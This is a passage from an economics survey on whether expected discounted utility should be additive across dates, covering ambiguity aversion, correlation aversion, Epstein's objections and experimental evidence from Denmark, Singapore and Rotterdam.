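The case for additivity across states rests on the fact that only one outcome occurs. *The Early Debates*, a history of the arguments over expected utility, illustrates this with a plane ticket to London and vouchers for London theatres. The two go well together, but a gamble that might give either one never gives both, so the vouchers are no reason to prefer a chance at the ticket. The independence condition rules out complementarity between gambles but allows it within an outcome. If an outcome is a whole consumption path, tonight's dinner and tomorrow's are parts of the same outcome and can affect each other's value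 in any way.

The strongest objection concerns ambiguity, which is uncertainty without definite probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, people prefer to bet on a draw from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls rather than one with unknown proportions, whether they bet on red or black. No single probability of red in the unknown urn explains both preferences.

Bastianello and Faro (2022), in *Choquet expected discounted utility*, apply this attitude to choice over time. A firm must choose between solar and carbon technology before an election. Solar pays 10 in 2022 if the Democrats win, carbon pays 10 in 2022 if the Republicans win, and the firm is indifferent between them. Now suppose the payments come in 2023 instead, and the Republicans promise a tax cut worth 7 to the firm in 2022, whichever technology it chooses. The table assumes linear utility and a discount factor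 of 0.9 from 2022 to 2023.

| Investment | Winner | 2022 | 2023 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Democrats | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| | Republicans | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Carbon | Democrats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Republicans | 7 | 10 | 16 |

A strong version of stationarity, together with standard conditions, implies expected discounted utility. It requires the firm to stay indifferent, because both investments moved by a year and gained the same tax cut. But solar now pays something whoever wins, while carbon pays nothing if the Democrats win. Bastianello and Faro argue that a cautious manager could reasonably prefer solar.

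They therefore apply the condition only when the inserted payment is comonotonic with the payments after it, which means that no two states rank them in opposite orders. The value of a plan then becomes

∫ Σ_t β^t u(c_t) dν,

where ν is a capacity. A capacity gives each event a weight between 0 and 1 and never gives a larger event less weight than a smaller one inside it, but the weights of an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. The integral is a Choquet integral. With two states, it equals the worse total plus the weight of the better state times the difference between the totals.

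Suppose the manager gives each party's victory a weight of 0.4. Before the change, both investments are worth 4. After it, solar is worth 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.8 and carbon is worth 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. With weights of 0.5, both would be worth 8 after the change. The manager behaves as if the probability of a Democratic victory could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges each investment by its worst case.

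Dependence matters here, as it does with weighted probabilities, even though utility is additive along every path. If the fairness of the coin in the running example were in doubt and each side had a weight of 0.4, the repeated plan would be worth 13.3 and the offsetting plan 14.2.

The Choquet model satisfies Mongin and Pivato's condition on rows as long as every state carries some weight, because a better path in one state then always raises the value of a plan. It violates their condition on columns, since the manager's ranking of the two payments in 2023 depends on what happens in 2022. The condition on columns therefore rules out a dislike of ambiguity.

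Ambiguity gives no reason to abandon expected utility for a coin known to be fair, and most of the examples about dependence use such coins. The objection has more force for elections and long-run economic growth. Replacing additive probabilities with a capacity also creates a problem over time. Bastianello and Faro note that the best-known rules for revising a capacity when news arrives can lead a person to make later choices that contradict her earlier plan.

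### Monotonicity

Monotonicity in Mongin and Pivato's sense requires that the numbers in the table measure something good for the person, and spending may not always be good for her. For example, someone might reasonably decline a year of luxury that would leave her dissatisfied with ordinary life afterwards. A defender can reply that the table should then record something closer to well-being than spending is.

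Bastianello and Faro use the name for a different condition. Under theirs, a plan that gives a path at least as good as another plan's in every state must be at least as good overall. This is close to Mongin and Pivato's condition on rows, and it is hard to dispute if one considers only outcomes. But two plans can give the same path in every state and reveal the state at different times. The condition requires indifference between them, so a person who prefers to know early, or not to know, must reject it. Recursive utility, in its usual form, drops this condition.

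### Separability across dates

Separability across dates makes models easy to solve, and Mongin and Pivato attribute much of its popularity to that. One can also defend it by redescribing the outcomes, so that if a change in living standards is unpleasant, the unpleasantness is included in the utility of the date when it occurs. Gilboa (1989), in *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, acknowledges this reply but objects that it can hide the structure of the preferences. Redescribing the outcomes also removes the advantage of easy solution, because utility at a date then depends on more than consumption at that date.

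His counterexample has four periods, each with a high payoff (H) or a low one (L), and a person who dislikes changes. She prefers HHLL to LHLH, which changes three times instead of once. For the same reason, she prefers LLHH to HLHL. Suppose her utility were a sum with a separate function for each period. HHLL and LHLH have the same payoffs in periods 2 and 3, so those terms cancel. The first preference then implies that H in period 1 and L in period 4 give more total utility than L in period 1 and H in period 4. Periods 2 and 3 also cancel in the second preference, which implies the opposite, so no choice of weights or period utilities can represent both.

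This is the Ellsberg paradox with periods in place of colours. Gilboa argues that the case for the condition is much weaker for periods because, unlike states, they do not exclude one another. He requires separability only for changes within an interval at whose edges the two streams agree. The value of a stream is then a weighted sum of utilities plus a term for each change from one period to the next. With utilities of 10 for H and 5 for L, equal weights of 1 and a penalty of 0.3 per unit of change in utility, HHLL is worth 28.5 and HLHL is worth 25.5.

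Habits produce a similar pattern. Mongin and Pivato describe the influence of today's consumption on tomorrow's utility as a worrying objection to additivity over time. Suppose a person doesn't discount, and her utility at the second date is the square root of the amount by which her consumption exceeds a fifth of what she consumed at the first. The repeated plan then has an expected utility of 14.21 and the offsetting plan 13.49, because consuming 25 gives her less utility after consuming 100 than after consuming 25.

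Someone who judges her life as a whole may instead care only about her total consumption. If each further unit adds less, she will prefer the offsetting plan, which guarantees a total of 125. With the square root of the total as her utility, the offsetting plan is worth 11.18 and the repeated plan 10.61. Or she may think that a life should contain at least one splendid period, which the offsetting plan also guarantees. None of these people makes an obvious mistake. Additivity requires all such considerations to be absent or to cancel exactly, and the objections give no reason to expect this.

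### Whether rationality requires neutrality

The argument that only one outcome can occur supports ranking plans by the average of V, but it doesn't support any particular choice of V. All the people in the last three paragraphs can maximise expected utility. Showing that rationality requires neutrality to dependence would take a separate argument about dates.

The most promising argument treats the dates of a life like the members of a society. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members and a social observer all maximise expected utility, and the observer respects unanimous preferences, the observer must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Mongin and Pivato's theorem strengthens this result, and the mathematics is the same with dates in place of people. According to this argument, two plans are equally good if each date's gamble is as good for that date in one plan as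 in the other, because there is nobody else for whom the difference could matter.

But the pattern may matter to the society itself. Gilboa gives the example of a planner who assigns high and low salaries to fair-haired and dark-haired employees in two cities. The planner can be impartial between cities and between hair colours and still object to putting all the low salaries in one city. There is an even stronger case for counting patterns across dates, because the same person lives through all of them. The view that only the quality of each moment matters is a substantive claim about what makes a life go well, and rejecting it does not by itself make a person irrational.

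Rejecting it does not make her plans inconsistent either. Under both additive utility and Epstein's more general class, her past consumption affects her later decisions only through the wealth it left her. With an arbitrary V she must also remember what she has consumed, because it may change how she values later consumption. This makes her planning problem harder, but if she maximises expected utility, keeps the same V and takes her past into account, she has no reason to abandon her plan.

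## Correlation aversion: the attitude that additivity sets to zero

Correlation aversion is a preference for less positive dependence between consumption at different dates, holding the marginal distributions fixed. In the running example, a correlation-averse person prefers the offsetting plan, which guarantees one good date and one bad date, to the repeated plan, which gives an even chance of two good dates or two bad ones.

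The general definition allows any low and high amount at each date. It compares two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gives either the low amounts at both dates or the high amounts at both dates. The second gives either low then high or high then low. A person is correlation averse if she prefers the second gamble whatever the amounts, correlation loving if she always prefers the first, and correlation neutral if she is always indifferent. The definition does not restrict her attitude to risk at a single date. Cardin and Ferretti, in *Some theory of bivariate risk attitude*, trace it to Bruno de Finetti in 1952 and, independently, Scott Richard in 1975.

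The independent plan gives all four paths with equal probability, so under expected utility its value is halfway between the values of the offsetting and repeated plans. A person therefore prefers the independent plan to the repeated one if and only if they prefer the offsetting plan to the repeated one. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, gives both comparisons and notes that the motive for avoiding the repeated plan is easy to understand, since it carries the risk of a "lifetime of misery".

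### Shifting probability between paths

Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, describe the correlation-increasing change that a correlation-averse person dislikes. Given a low and a high level of consumption at each date, the change takes probability ε from each of the two mixed paths, low then high and high then low. It adds ε to the path that is low at both dates and ε to the path that is high at both dates. Each level at each date loses ε on one path and gains it on another, so the marginal distributions stay the same. If ε is 1/4, the change turns the offsetting plan into the independent plan, and a second change of the same size turns the independent plan into the repeated plan.

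With two levels at each date, any two plans with the same marginal distributions differ by one such change, so one of them has more dependence. With three or more levels, the changes can go in different directions in different parts of the distribution. Epstein and Tanny prove that a sequence of correlation-increasing changes leads from one plan to another exactly when the marginal distributions match and the second plan is at least as likely to have low consumption at both dates, wherever one draws the line for "low" at each date. Every correlation-averse expected-utility maximiser likes the first plan at least as much as the second under exactly the same condition.

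The ordinary correlation coefficient is a less reliable guide. Each of the following plans gives four paths with probability 1/4 each.

| Plan | Four equally likely paths | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (25, 25), (50, 50), (50, 100), (100, 50) | 0.16 |
| B | (25, 50), (50, 25), (50, 50), (100, 100) | 0.79 |

At both dates, both plans give 25 with probability 1/4, 50 with probability 1/2 and 100 with probability 1/4. Consumption at the two dates is much more highly correlated under plan B, but only plan A can leave the person with 25 at both dates. Someone who cares only about avoiding that outcome is correlation averse by the definition above, and she prefers plan B. Epstein and Tanny show that the covariance determines which plan every correlation-averse person prefers only in special cases, such as normally distributed consumption.

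### The cross-derivative test

Under expected utility, one can read the attitude to dependence off the utility function. Let V(c_0, c_1) be the utility of a path, and let V_0, V_1 and V_01 be its derivatives with respect to consumption at the first date, at the second date and at both in turn. The value of the repeated plan minus that of the offsetting plan is

½ [V(100, 100) + V(25, 25) − V(100, 25) − V(25, 100)].

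The bracket is the value a good second date adds after a good first date, minus the value it adds after a bad one. If V is smooth, this equals the integral of V_01 over the square in which both amounts run from 25 to 100. So if V_01 is negative everywhere, the repeated plan is worth less than the offsetting plan, and the same argument works for any other amounts. If V_01 is instead positive at some point and continuous, it is positive on a small rectangle around that point, and the person prefers positive dependence between the amounts at the rectangle's corners.

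When utility is additive, V_0 = u'(c_0), which doesn't depend on c_1, so V_01 is zero everywhere and the person is correlation neutral. Epstein and Tanny credit the test to Richard, who compares three separable forms of utility in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975) and finds that only the "negative multiplicative form" has correlation aversion.

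The sign of V_01 also distinguishes the people in the earlier examples. If utility is the square root of total consumption, V_01 is negative, because an extra unit adds less utility when the total is already large. V_01 is positive for the person whose habits make 25 unpleasant after 100, and she prefers the repeated plan. In Epstein's stationary model, V_01 is negative when the discount factor falls as consumption rises.

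To measure the strength of the attitude, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, use the coefficient

κ = −2V_01 / (V_0 + V_1).

To interpret κ for small risks, suppose consumption is c at both dates, and a coin toss moves it up or down by a small amount d at each. A person who faces the same movement at both dates would give up about κd² of consumption at each date to have the movements go in opposite directions instead.

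### A concave function of lifetime utility

In 1974 Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman proposed a way to compare the risk aversion of people who consume several goods. Their approach also gives the simplest model of correlation aversion over time. Take the discounted sum of period utilities, apply an increasing function h, and then take the expected value:

E[h(Σ_t β^t u(c_t))].

Because h is increasing, it doesn't change the ranking of any two sure paths, so choices without risk reveal β and u but nothing about h. If h is linear, the formula is expected discounted utility. If h is concave, the person dislikes gambles over lifetime utility. With two dates,

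V_01 = h''(S) β u'(c_0) u'(c_1),

where S is lifetime utility, so V_01 is negative exactly when h'' is.

In the running example, with square-root utility and β = 0.9, let h be the natural logarithm. The repeated plan gives a lifetime utility of 19 or 9.5. The average of their logarithms is the logarithm of 13.44, so she considers the plan as good as a certain lifetime utility of 13.44. The table also converts these utility equivalents into the constant daily consumption that would give them.

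| Plan | Utility equivalent, h linear | Utility equivalent, h = ln | Equivalent constant consumption, h = ln |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 14.25 | 13.44 | 50.00 |
| Independent | 14.25 | 13.84 | 53.02 |
| Offsetting | 14.25 | 14.25 | 56.23 |

The variance of lifetime utility, which expected discounted utility ignores, now lowers a plan's value. The loss is roughly half the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.8 for the repeated plan and almost zero for the offsetting plan.

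Kihlstrom and Mirman argued that we should compare two people's risk aversion only if they rank sure outcomes the same way. Otherwise one person might turn down a gamble for a sure path because she particularly likes that path, and we would learn nothing about her attitude to risk. The function h satisfies this condition. As Epstein explains in *Behavior under risk*, anyone who rejects a gamble in favour of a sure path when h is linear also rejects it when h is concave, but the reverse need not hold.

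The sum inside h need not be additive. If S(c_0, c_1) is any function that ranks sure paths, the cross-derivative of h(S) is

h''(S) S_0 S_1 + h'(S) S_01.

The first term comes from risk attitude and the second from how the dates interact under certainty. *Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function* separates them this way. The two terms can offset each other. For the person with habits, S_01 is positive. Taking the logarithm of her utility changes the utility equivalents of the repeated and offsetting plans from 14.21 and 13.49 to 13.40 and 13.43, so the two terms almost cancel. Someone whose utility is √c_0 × √c_1 is correlation loving, but taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum and makes her exactly neutral.

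### Risk at one date, smooth consumption and timing

Correlation aversion neither implies nor follows from risk aversion at a single date. Additive square-root utility combines risk aversion at each date with correlation neutrality. Over the range of the example, the utility function c_0 + c_1 − 0.002 c_0 c_1 combines risk neutrality at each date with correlation aversion. It is linear in consumption at either date when consumption at the other is fixed, so a person with this utility is indifferent to a fair gamble at one date. She is correlation averse because V_01 is −0.002, and she values the repeated plan at 114.4 and the offsetting plan at 120.

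The two attitudes interact when a person faces risks at both dates. Suppose her utility is the square root of total consumption and she has the offsetting plan. An insurer offers to replace the gamble at the second date with its average, 62.5. She should refuse, even though she is averse to risk at each date taken alone. Without the insurance, her total is a certain 125, which gives utility 11.18. With it, her total would be 162.5 or 87.5, which gives average utility 11.05. *On risk aversion with two risks* (Finkelshtain, Kella and Scarsini, 1999) shows that a person's utility must be additively separable for her to dislike one risk regardless of how it depends on the other.

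Correlation aversion doesn't require a taste for smooth consumption, which concerns sure paths. The person who cares only about her total is correlation averse, though she likes 100 then 25 as much as 62.5 twice. A taste for smooth consumption is even a reason to prefer the repeated plan, because its consumption never changes between dates in either state, while the offsetting plan always has one good and one bad date. Under additive utility, the repeated plan's smoothness between dates exactly cancels its greater risk between states. Without discounting, and with square-root utility, a sure 100 then 25 is worth a constant 56.25 a day, and so is a coin toss between 100 at both dates and 25 at both. With h = ln, the sure path is still worth 56.25, but the coin toss is worth only 50. When sure preferences are additive, correlation aversion therefore means minding differences between states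 more than equal differences between dates.

Correlation aversion also does not involve a wish to know outcomes early. The repeated and offsetting plans each use one coin toss, which can happen at the same time in both. A person who maximises the expected value of h(S) has expected utility over consumption paths, and is therefore indifferent to the timing of information, however concave h is.

### Related terms

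Economists use several names for these attitudes, and some of the names have more than one meaning. Richard's multivariate risk aversion and Van den Heuvel's temporal risk aversion are both what Epstein and Tanny call correlation aversion. Kihlstrom and Mirman's multivariate risk aversion instead requires a person to prefer the average of a gamble over several goods to the gamble itself, which means that V is concave. Additive square-root utility satisfies this requirement, but the function c_0 + c_1 − 0.002 c_0 c_1 does not, since it gives the offsetting plan a value of 120 and a sure 62.5 at both dates a value of only 117.2.

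Intertemporal hedging, a term that Stanca traces to recent work by Asen Kochov and by Antoine Bommier and co-authors, extends the comparison between matched and offsetting outcomes to settings without given probabilities. Stanca reserves the name correlation aversion for a stricter condition that covers comparisons in which greater dependence also brings earlier news. To meet it, a person who values early news must dislike the dependence enough to outweigh that benefit. In *Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science*, Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Rey also describe correlation aversion as a preference for hedging, in the everyday sense of combining assets whose returns tend to offset each other.

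Traeger (2010), in *Intertemporal Risk Aversion*, introduced the related concept of intertemporal risk aversion to solve a measurement problem. In his example, Robinson Crusoe rates the quality of coconuts on a chart. Quality has no natural unit or zero, so the usual measure of risk aversion depends on the scale Robinson chooses, and changing the scale can turn him from risk averse to risk loving. The measure also varies between goods. For example, someone with expected utility √x × y^(3/2) over two goods has a relative risk aversion of 1/2 for the first and −1/2 for the second.

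Traeger's definition does not use scales. It starts from two sure paths that a person finds equally good, although they differ at some dates. The high path takes the better outcome at each date, and the low path takes the worse one. She is intertemporally risk averse if she prefers either of the original paths to an even chance of the high path or the low path. Without discounting, the paths 100 then 25 and 25 then 100 are equally good. The high path is then 100 at both dates and the low path is 25 at both dates, so an even chance of the two is the repeated plan. With square-root utility, either sure path gives a lifetime utility of 15, while the repeated plan gives an even chance of 20 or 10, so Traeger can interpret the attitude as risk aversion with respect to welfare.

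In his model, preferences over sure paths are additive, a function f describes attitudes to risk, and a function g describes substitution over time. A person is intertemporally risk averse exactly when f(g⁻¹(·)), which corresponds to h, is concave. If she also maximises expected utility over paths, intertemporal risk aversion coincides with correlation aversion. It is still well defined if she cares about when information arrives, but it assumes additivity over sure paths, which the definition of correlation aversion doesn't.

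### Bommier's relation

Under additive utility, relative risk aversion at a date and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution are reciprocals of each other. Bommier (2007), in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, showed that correlation aversion accounts for any gap between them. Let R_0 and R_1 be relative risk aversion at the two dates, ψ the elasticity, and M the ratio of marginal utilities V_0/V_1. As Andersen and colleagues write it, his relation is

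(1/ψ)(1 + M c_0/c_1) = R_0 + (M c_0/c_1) R_1 − κ c_0 (1 + M).

The relation is an identity that holds for any smooth V. It is easier to interpret when consumption is the same amount c at both dates, because it then becomes

(R_0 + M R_1)/(1 + M) = 1/ψ + κc.

The left side is a weighted average of risk aversion at the two dates. It exceeds 1/ψ if the person is correlation averse, equals it if she is neutral, and is below it if she is correlation loving. In the example with h = ln, 1/ψ is 0.5 and κc is 0.249. Relative risk aversion is 0.763 at the first date and 0.737 at the second, and the weighted average is 0.749.

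The gap depends on how long a risk lasts. Van den Heuvel takes u to be the power function with parameter γ and chooses h so that relative risk aversion is α for gambles that change consumption at every date in the same proportion. The person is correlation averse if α exceeds γ. For a gamble at one date, with consumption at the others known, her relative risk aversion is

γ + (α − γ) × (that date's share of lifetime utility).

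The logarithm in the example corresponds to α = 1 and γ = 1/2, so the repeated plan is worth 50 a day. Someone with γ = 1 would put the same value on an even chance of 100 or 25 at one date. With 50 equal, undiscounted dates instead of two, risk aversion for a gamble at one date would be 0.51, while α would still be 1.

There may be limits to how far the two attitudes can reasonably diverge. An impatient person who has an even chance of a large or a small prize, one paid today and the other later, would presumably want the large prize paid today. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, find that in a broad class of models this property holds only if risk aversion and the inverse elasticity are close enough. To see why, suppose that h is concave, the prizes are 100 and 25, there is no other consumption, and the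 later date has a discount factor of 0.9. If the large prize comes first, lifetime utility is 10 or 4.5. If the small prize comes first, it is 5 or 9. The first gamble has a higher mean but a wider spread. The two are equally good when h = ln, and with the more concave h(S) = −1/S she prefers the large prize late, although she is impatient about sure payments.

### Dependence on the distant past

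Epstein's first objection to the device is that it makes attitudes to risk depend on past consumption in an implausible way. By date T, the person has already accumulated some lifetime utility, and this stays inside h:

E_T[h(Σ_(t<T) β^t u(c_t) + Σ_(t≥T) β^t u(c_t))].

In the running example with h = ln, an even chance of 100 or 25 at the second date is as good as a sure 53.7 if she consumed 100 at the first date, and as good as a sure 52.7 if she consumed 25. An effect of this kind is plausible, because a person who has lived well so far may feel freer to take chances. It is less plausible that the earliest consumption should matter most, as it does here because consumption at date t has weight β^t. If β is 0.9 and consumption has been constant, a small change in her consumption 20 periods ago affects her present attitude to risk about 7.4 times as much as the same change in the previous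 period. Epstein adds that similar problems arise when period utility itself depends on earlier consumption.

She could avoid this by applying h at each date only to the utility still to come, but then she would not keep to her plans. Suppose she knows that she will consume 100 at the first date and must choose between the gamble at the second date and a sure 53. When she plans ahead, she prefers the gamble, which is worth 53.7 to her. If at the second date she ignores what she has already consumed, the gamble is worth 50, and she takes the sure 53. Van den Heuvel notes that Kihlstrom studied consumers of this type in 2007.

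### Stationarity and discounting

Epstein's second objection is that a curved h is incompatible with stationary preferences and discounting together. The argument is short if past consumption has no influence. Stationarity then requires a person to rank gambles over later lifetime utility, x, in the same way whether x starts today or follows a known amount c. The functions h(x) and h(u(c) + βx) must therefore rank all gambles over x alike, which is possible only if

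h(u(c) + βx) = A + B h(x)

for some numbers A and B that do not depend on x. Let R(x) = −h''(x)/h'(x) be the curvature of h. Differentiating twice and dividing gives

β R(u(c) + βx) = R(x).

Suppose she consumes c for ever, so that x = u(c)/(1 − β). Then u(c) + βx = x, and the equation becomes βR(x) = R(x). Since β is below 1, R(x) must be zero. This holds for every c, so h is linear and the person is correlation neutral.

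A given change in consumption moves lifetime utility by less the further away it is, so a curved h makes a gamble look less risky from a distance than when its date arrives, even if nothing else has changed. Epstein allows preferences to depend on past consumption and shows that if a utility function satisfies stationarity and discounts along constant paths, no strictly concave transformation of it can also satisfy stationarity.

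### The exponential case

The first objection does not apply to the curved function h(S) = −exp(−θS), where the positive number θ measures aversion to risk in lifetime utility. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past utility multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same positive number and cannot affect her choices. With θ = 0.1, the repeated, independent and offsetting plans have utility equivalents of 13.16, 13.69 and 14.25.

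The second objection still applies. By date T the discount factors have shrunk the remaining utilities, so she behaves like someone who starts afresh with θβ^T in place of θ. If she faces the repeated plan ten periods later, she finds it as good as a certain 13.86 in the utility units of that time, compared with 13.16 at the start. Her correlation aversion fades as she gets older only because discounting began at an earlier date. The exponential avoids both problems only without discounting. Applying the exponential afresh at each date to next period's value keeps θ constant but gives up expected utility over consumption paths.

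### Replies to the objections

Van den Heuvel defends the device by pointing out that past consumption also matters in models with habits or durable goods. A person who remembers her past also has consistent preferences. He considers the device a smaller departure from the standard model than its main rivals because it stays within expected utility and does not require a preference about when news arrives.

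Van den Heuvel replies that the complaint about the distant past assumes constant consumption and β below 1. If consumption grows and γ is below 1, discounted utility can rise over time, so that a 1 per cent change in recent consumption matters more than a 1 per cent change long ago. With γ = 1/2 and steady growth of 2 per cent a period, this requires β to be above about 0.990. If γ is 1 or more and consumption grows, the reply works only if β exceeds 1. The result also concerns percentage changes, and an extra dollar consumed long ago still counts for more than an extra dollar consumed recently whenever β is below 1 and consumption grows. Because discounted utility rises over time, the sum over an infinite future doesn't converge, so he solves the model for a finite horizon and then lets the horizon grow.

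Epstein claims a prima facie case for more general models, not that expected utility is inadequate for every choice over time. His objections are most serious when a model covers a lifetime or an unlimited future. They matter much less for a few payments within a year, when β^t hardly varies and the distant past is the same in every option. Andersen and colleagues use the device in that setting, with a power function for h, to estimate the correlation aversion of adults in Denmark from their choices between gambles.

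## Experiments on dependence between payments at different dates

To test whether people care about dependence, an experimenter has to offer them uncertain payments at two or more dates and vary the dependence between the payments while keeping the chances at each date the same. Few studies have done this with real money. On average, their subjects preferred payments that offset each other, but many individuals showed no preference, and the size of the effect varies considerably between methods. The payments were in cash, which subjects could save or spend when they liked, so the results are less informative about consumption than about winnings.

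### Choices between two lotteries

In autumn 2009, Andersen and colleagues ran an experiment with a representative sample of 413 adults in Denmark. Subjects chose between two lotteries, each paying a prize at two dates. The offsetting lottery paid a large prize first and a small one later with probability p, and otherwise the reverse. The repeated lottery paid the large prize at both dates with probability p, and otherwise the small prize at both. In one version the prizes were 3,850 and 100 kroner, roughly 770 and 20 US dollars at the time. Each subject made 40 choices in four sets of ten, with p rising from 0.1 to 1 within each set. The gap between payments ranged from two weeks to a year.

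Both lotteries give the same chance of the large prize at the first date. At the second date, the chance is 1 − p in the offsetting lottery and p in the repeated one. Someone with additive utility therefore takes the offsetting lottery when p is below 1/2 and the repeated one when p is above 1/2, whatever her u and β. A correlation-averse person switches to the repeated lottery only at some higher p.

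To measure the strength of this tendency, the researchers assumed that people maximise the expected value of h(S) = S^(1−η)/(1−η), where S is discounted utility. If η is 0 the model is additive, and a positive η means correlation aversion. Subjects also chose between gambles paid at a single date and between sure amounts at different dates, which helped to identify γ and the discount rate. The researchers estimated η at 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40, γ at 0.35, and the discount rate at 11.4 per cent a year.

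This is a moderate degree of correlation aversion. Without discounting, someone with these preferences would value the repeated plan in the running example at a constant 55.5 a day and the offsetting plan at 58.2. The effect in money is bigger with the large prizes. At p = 1/2, the repeated lottery pays 3,950 kroner on average over the two dates. The same person would give up 1,522 kroner of that to avoid the risk, 612 of it because of correlation aversion.

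The sign of the effect is better established than its size. With prizes of 3,850 and 100, the estimates imply indifference at a p of about 0.58. Since p moved in steps of 0.1, a subject with these preferences who made no mistakes would differ from an additive person only in the row where p was 1/2, so the estimated size depends heavily on how the model treats mistakes. It also depends on the shape of h. When Andersen and colleagues replaced the power function with a more flexible one, they found stronger correlation aversion, but the estimated discount rate fell to 1.3 per cent and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 2.85 to 1.08.

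Sebastian Ebert and Gijs van de Kuilen also asked subjects to choose directly between offsetting and repeated risks. Rohde and Yu report that subjects in Ebert and van de Kuilen's 2019 paper made the correlation-averse choice in 1.92 cases out of 3 on average. Subjects could not express indifference, and choosing at random would have given 1.5. An earlier version, *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences* (2015), paired money with waiting time and with another person's money.

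### Budgets spread over states and dates

Lanier and colleagues tested correlation attitudes without assuming a formula for utility. In their experiment, 103 undergraduates in Singapore each made 41 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens among two states and two dates, at varying prices. One randomly chosen decision counted for payment, at 0.20 Singapore dollars a unit.

They scored each subject with an efficiency index, which measures how much of her budget she must have wasted if a given hypothesis about her preferences is true. Suppose a payment in state 1 costs 0.8 tokens a unit at either date, and a payment in state 2 costs 1 token a unit. A subject buys 50 units in state 1 at the first date and 60 units in state 2 at the second, which costs 40 + 60 = 100 tokens. Because the states are equally likely, moving the 60 units to state 1 would leave both marginal distributions unchanged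 and reduce their cost to 48 tokens. A correlation-neutral person would find this plan equally good, and it costs 88 tokens in total. If the subject is correlation neutral, she therefore wasted at least 12 per cent of her budget, so her index for neutrality is at most 0.88.

An index of 1 means that all of a subject's choices fit the hypothesis exactly, and an index of 0.95 means that they fit if she is allowed to waste up to 5 per cent of each budget. The table gives the percentage of subjects who reach each level.

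| Hypothesis | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises some utility function | 71.8 | 90.3 | 97.1 |
| Treats the two states alike and prefers earlier payment | 55.3 | 79.6 | 91.3 |
| Correlation neutral | 14.6 | 22.3 | 56.3 |
| Correlation averse, with the conditions in the second row | 51.5 | 75.7 | 89.3 |
| Correlation loving, with the conditions in the second row | 16.5 | 26.2 | 52.4 |

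At the 0.95 level, adding correlation aversion to the conditions in the second row excludes only four more subjects. The test for aversion is easier to pass than the test for neutrality, since a neutral person also counts as weakly averse. But the test for correlation loving is just as easy to pass, and only about a quarter of the subjects pass it. Of all subjects, 68 per cent fit aversion better than loving, 6 per cent fit loving better, and the rest had equal scores on the two.

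The incentives were weak. Five tokens were worth about one Singapore dollar, and each decision had a 1 in 52 chance of counting for payment, because the sessions included 11 other tasks. Wasting 5 per cent of a budget therefore cost about two cents on average. Small incentives can explain careless choices, but not why the departures from neutrality leaned so strongly towards hedging.

### Valuing one plan at a time

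People who compare a repeated and an offsetting lottery side by side may notice a difference that they would otherwise ignore. Rohde and Yu therefore had 256 students in Rotterdam value each plan separately. Each plan paid out twice, each time 5 or 10 euros with equal probability, and the two payments were repeated, independent or offsetting. For each of the three plans, every subject made 20 choices between the plan and a sure amount of 1 to 20 euros today. The amount at which she switched was her present certainty equivalent for the plan.

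The table shows the average differences between these values, as percentages of the value of the independent plan.

| Payment dates | Independent minus repeated | Offsetting minus independent | Offsetting minus repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today and 4 weeks | −0.7 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 1 and 5 weeks | −2.1 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 and 24 weeks | 0.8 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

Subjects valued the offsetting plan more than the repeated one for all three pairs of dates. The differences were statistically significant but smaller than the effect of ordinary risk aversion. Subjects valued a sure 7.50 euros at each date 9 per cent more than the independent plan for the first pair of dates, and about 26 per cent more for the other two. Most of the correlation aversion came from subjects preferring the offsetting plan to the independent one. The average difference between the independent and repeated plans was close to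 zero, although rank tests, which are less sensitive to extreme answers, showed some aversion to the repeated plan for two of the three pairs.

Depending on the dates, 31 to 38 per cent of subjects valued the independent plan above the repeated one, 21 to 27 per cent preferred the repeated plan, and 40 to 43 per cent gave both the same value. Some of this apparent neutrality may be an artefact of the lists. If the sure amounts rose in steps of 1 euro, each step was 7 to 10 per cent of the average value of a plan, so a subject with a preference worth less than a step could easily have given both plans the same value.

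Rohde and Yu also found that only 32 to 42 per cent of subjects had the same attitude to positive and negative dependence. Under expected utility the two attitudes must agree, because the value of the independent plan is exactly halfway between the values of the positively and negatively dependent plans. The other subjects therefore violated expected utility, whatever function V they used to value a consumption path.

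Imprecise answers would produce much the same result, however. The independent plan enters the two comparisons with opposite signs, so a subject who overvalues it seems averse to positive dependence in one comparison and fond of it in the other, where the alternative is the offsetting plan. Rohde and Yu did find a negative correlation, of −0.34 to −0.44, between the two measures. If the two attitudes were unrelated, they would match by chance for about a third of subjects, close to the share the experiment found. The results are therefore a reason to doubt expected utility, but they don't show how many people really violate it.

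### How probability weighting can produce the pattern

Rohde and Yu use rank-dependent utility, the model with a weighting function w on cumulative probabilities counted from the best path down, to show how the two attitudes can come apart. For the plans in the running example, the value of the independent plan minus that of the repeated plan is

[w(3/4) − 2w(1/2) + w(1/4)] × β(u(100) − u(25)),

and the value of the offsetting plan minus that of the independent plan is

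[1 − w(3/4) − w(1/4)] × β(u(100) − u(25)).

Both brackets are zero if w(p) = p. Otherwise they depend on different features of w, so they need not have the same sign. The table uses square-root utility and β = 0.9.

| w(1/4), w(1/2), w(3/4) | Repeated | Independent | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 14.25 | 14.25 | 14.25 |
| 0.29, 0.42, 0.57 | 13.49 | 13.58 | 14.21 |
| 0.25, 0.45, 0.60 | 13.78 | 13.55 | 14.23 |
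| 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 | 13.78 | 14.45 | 14.23 |

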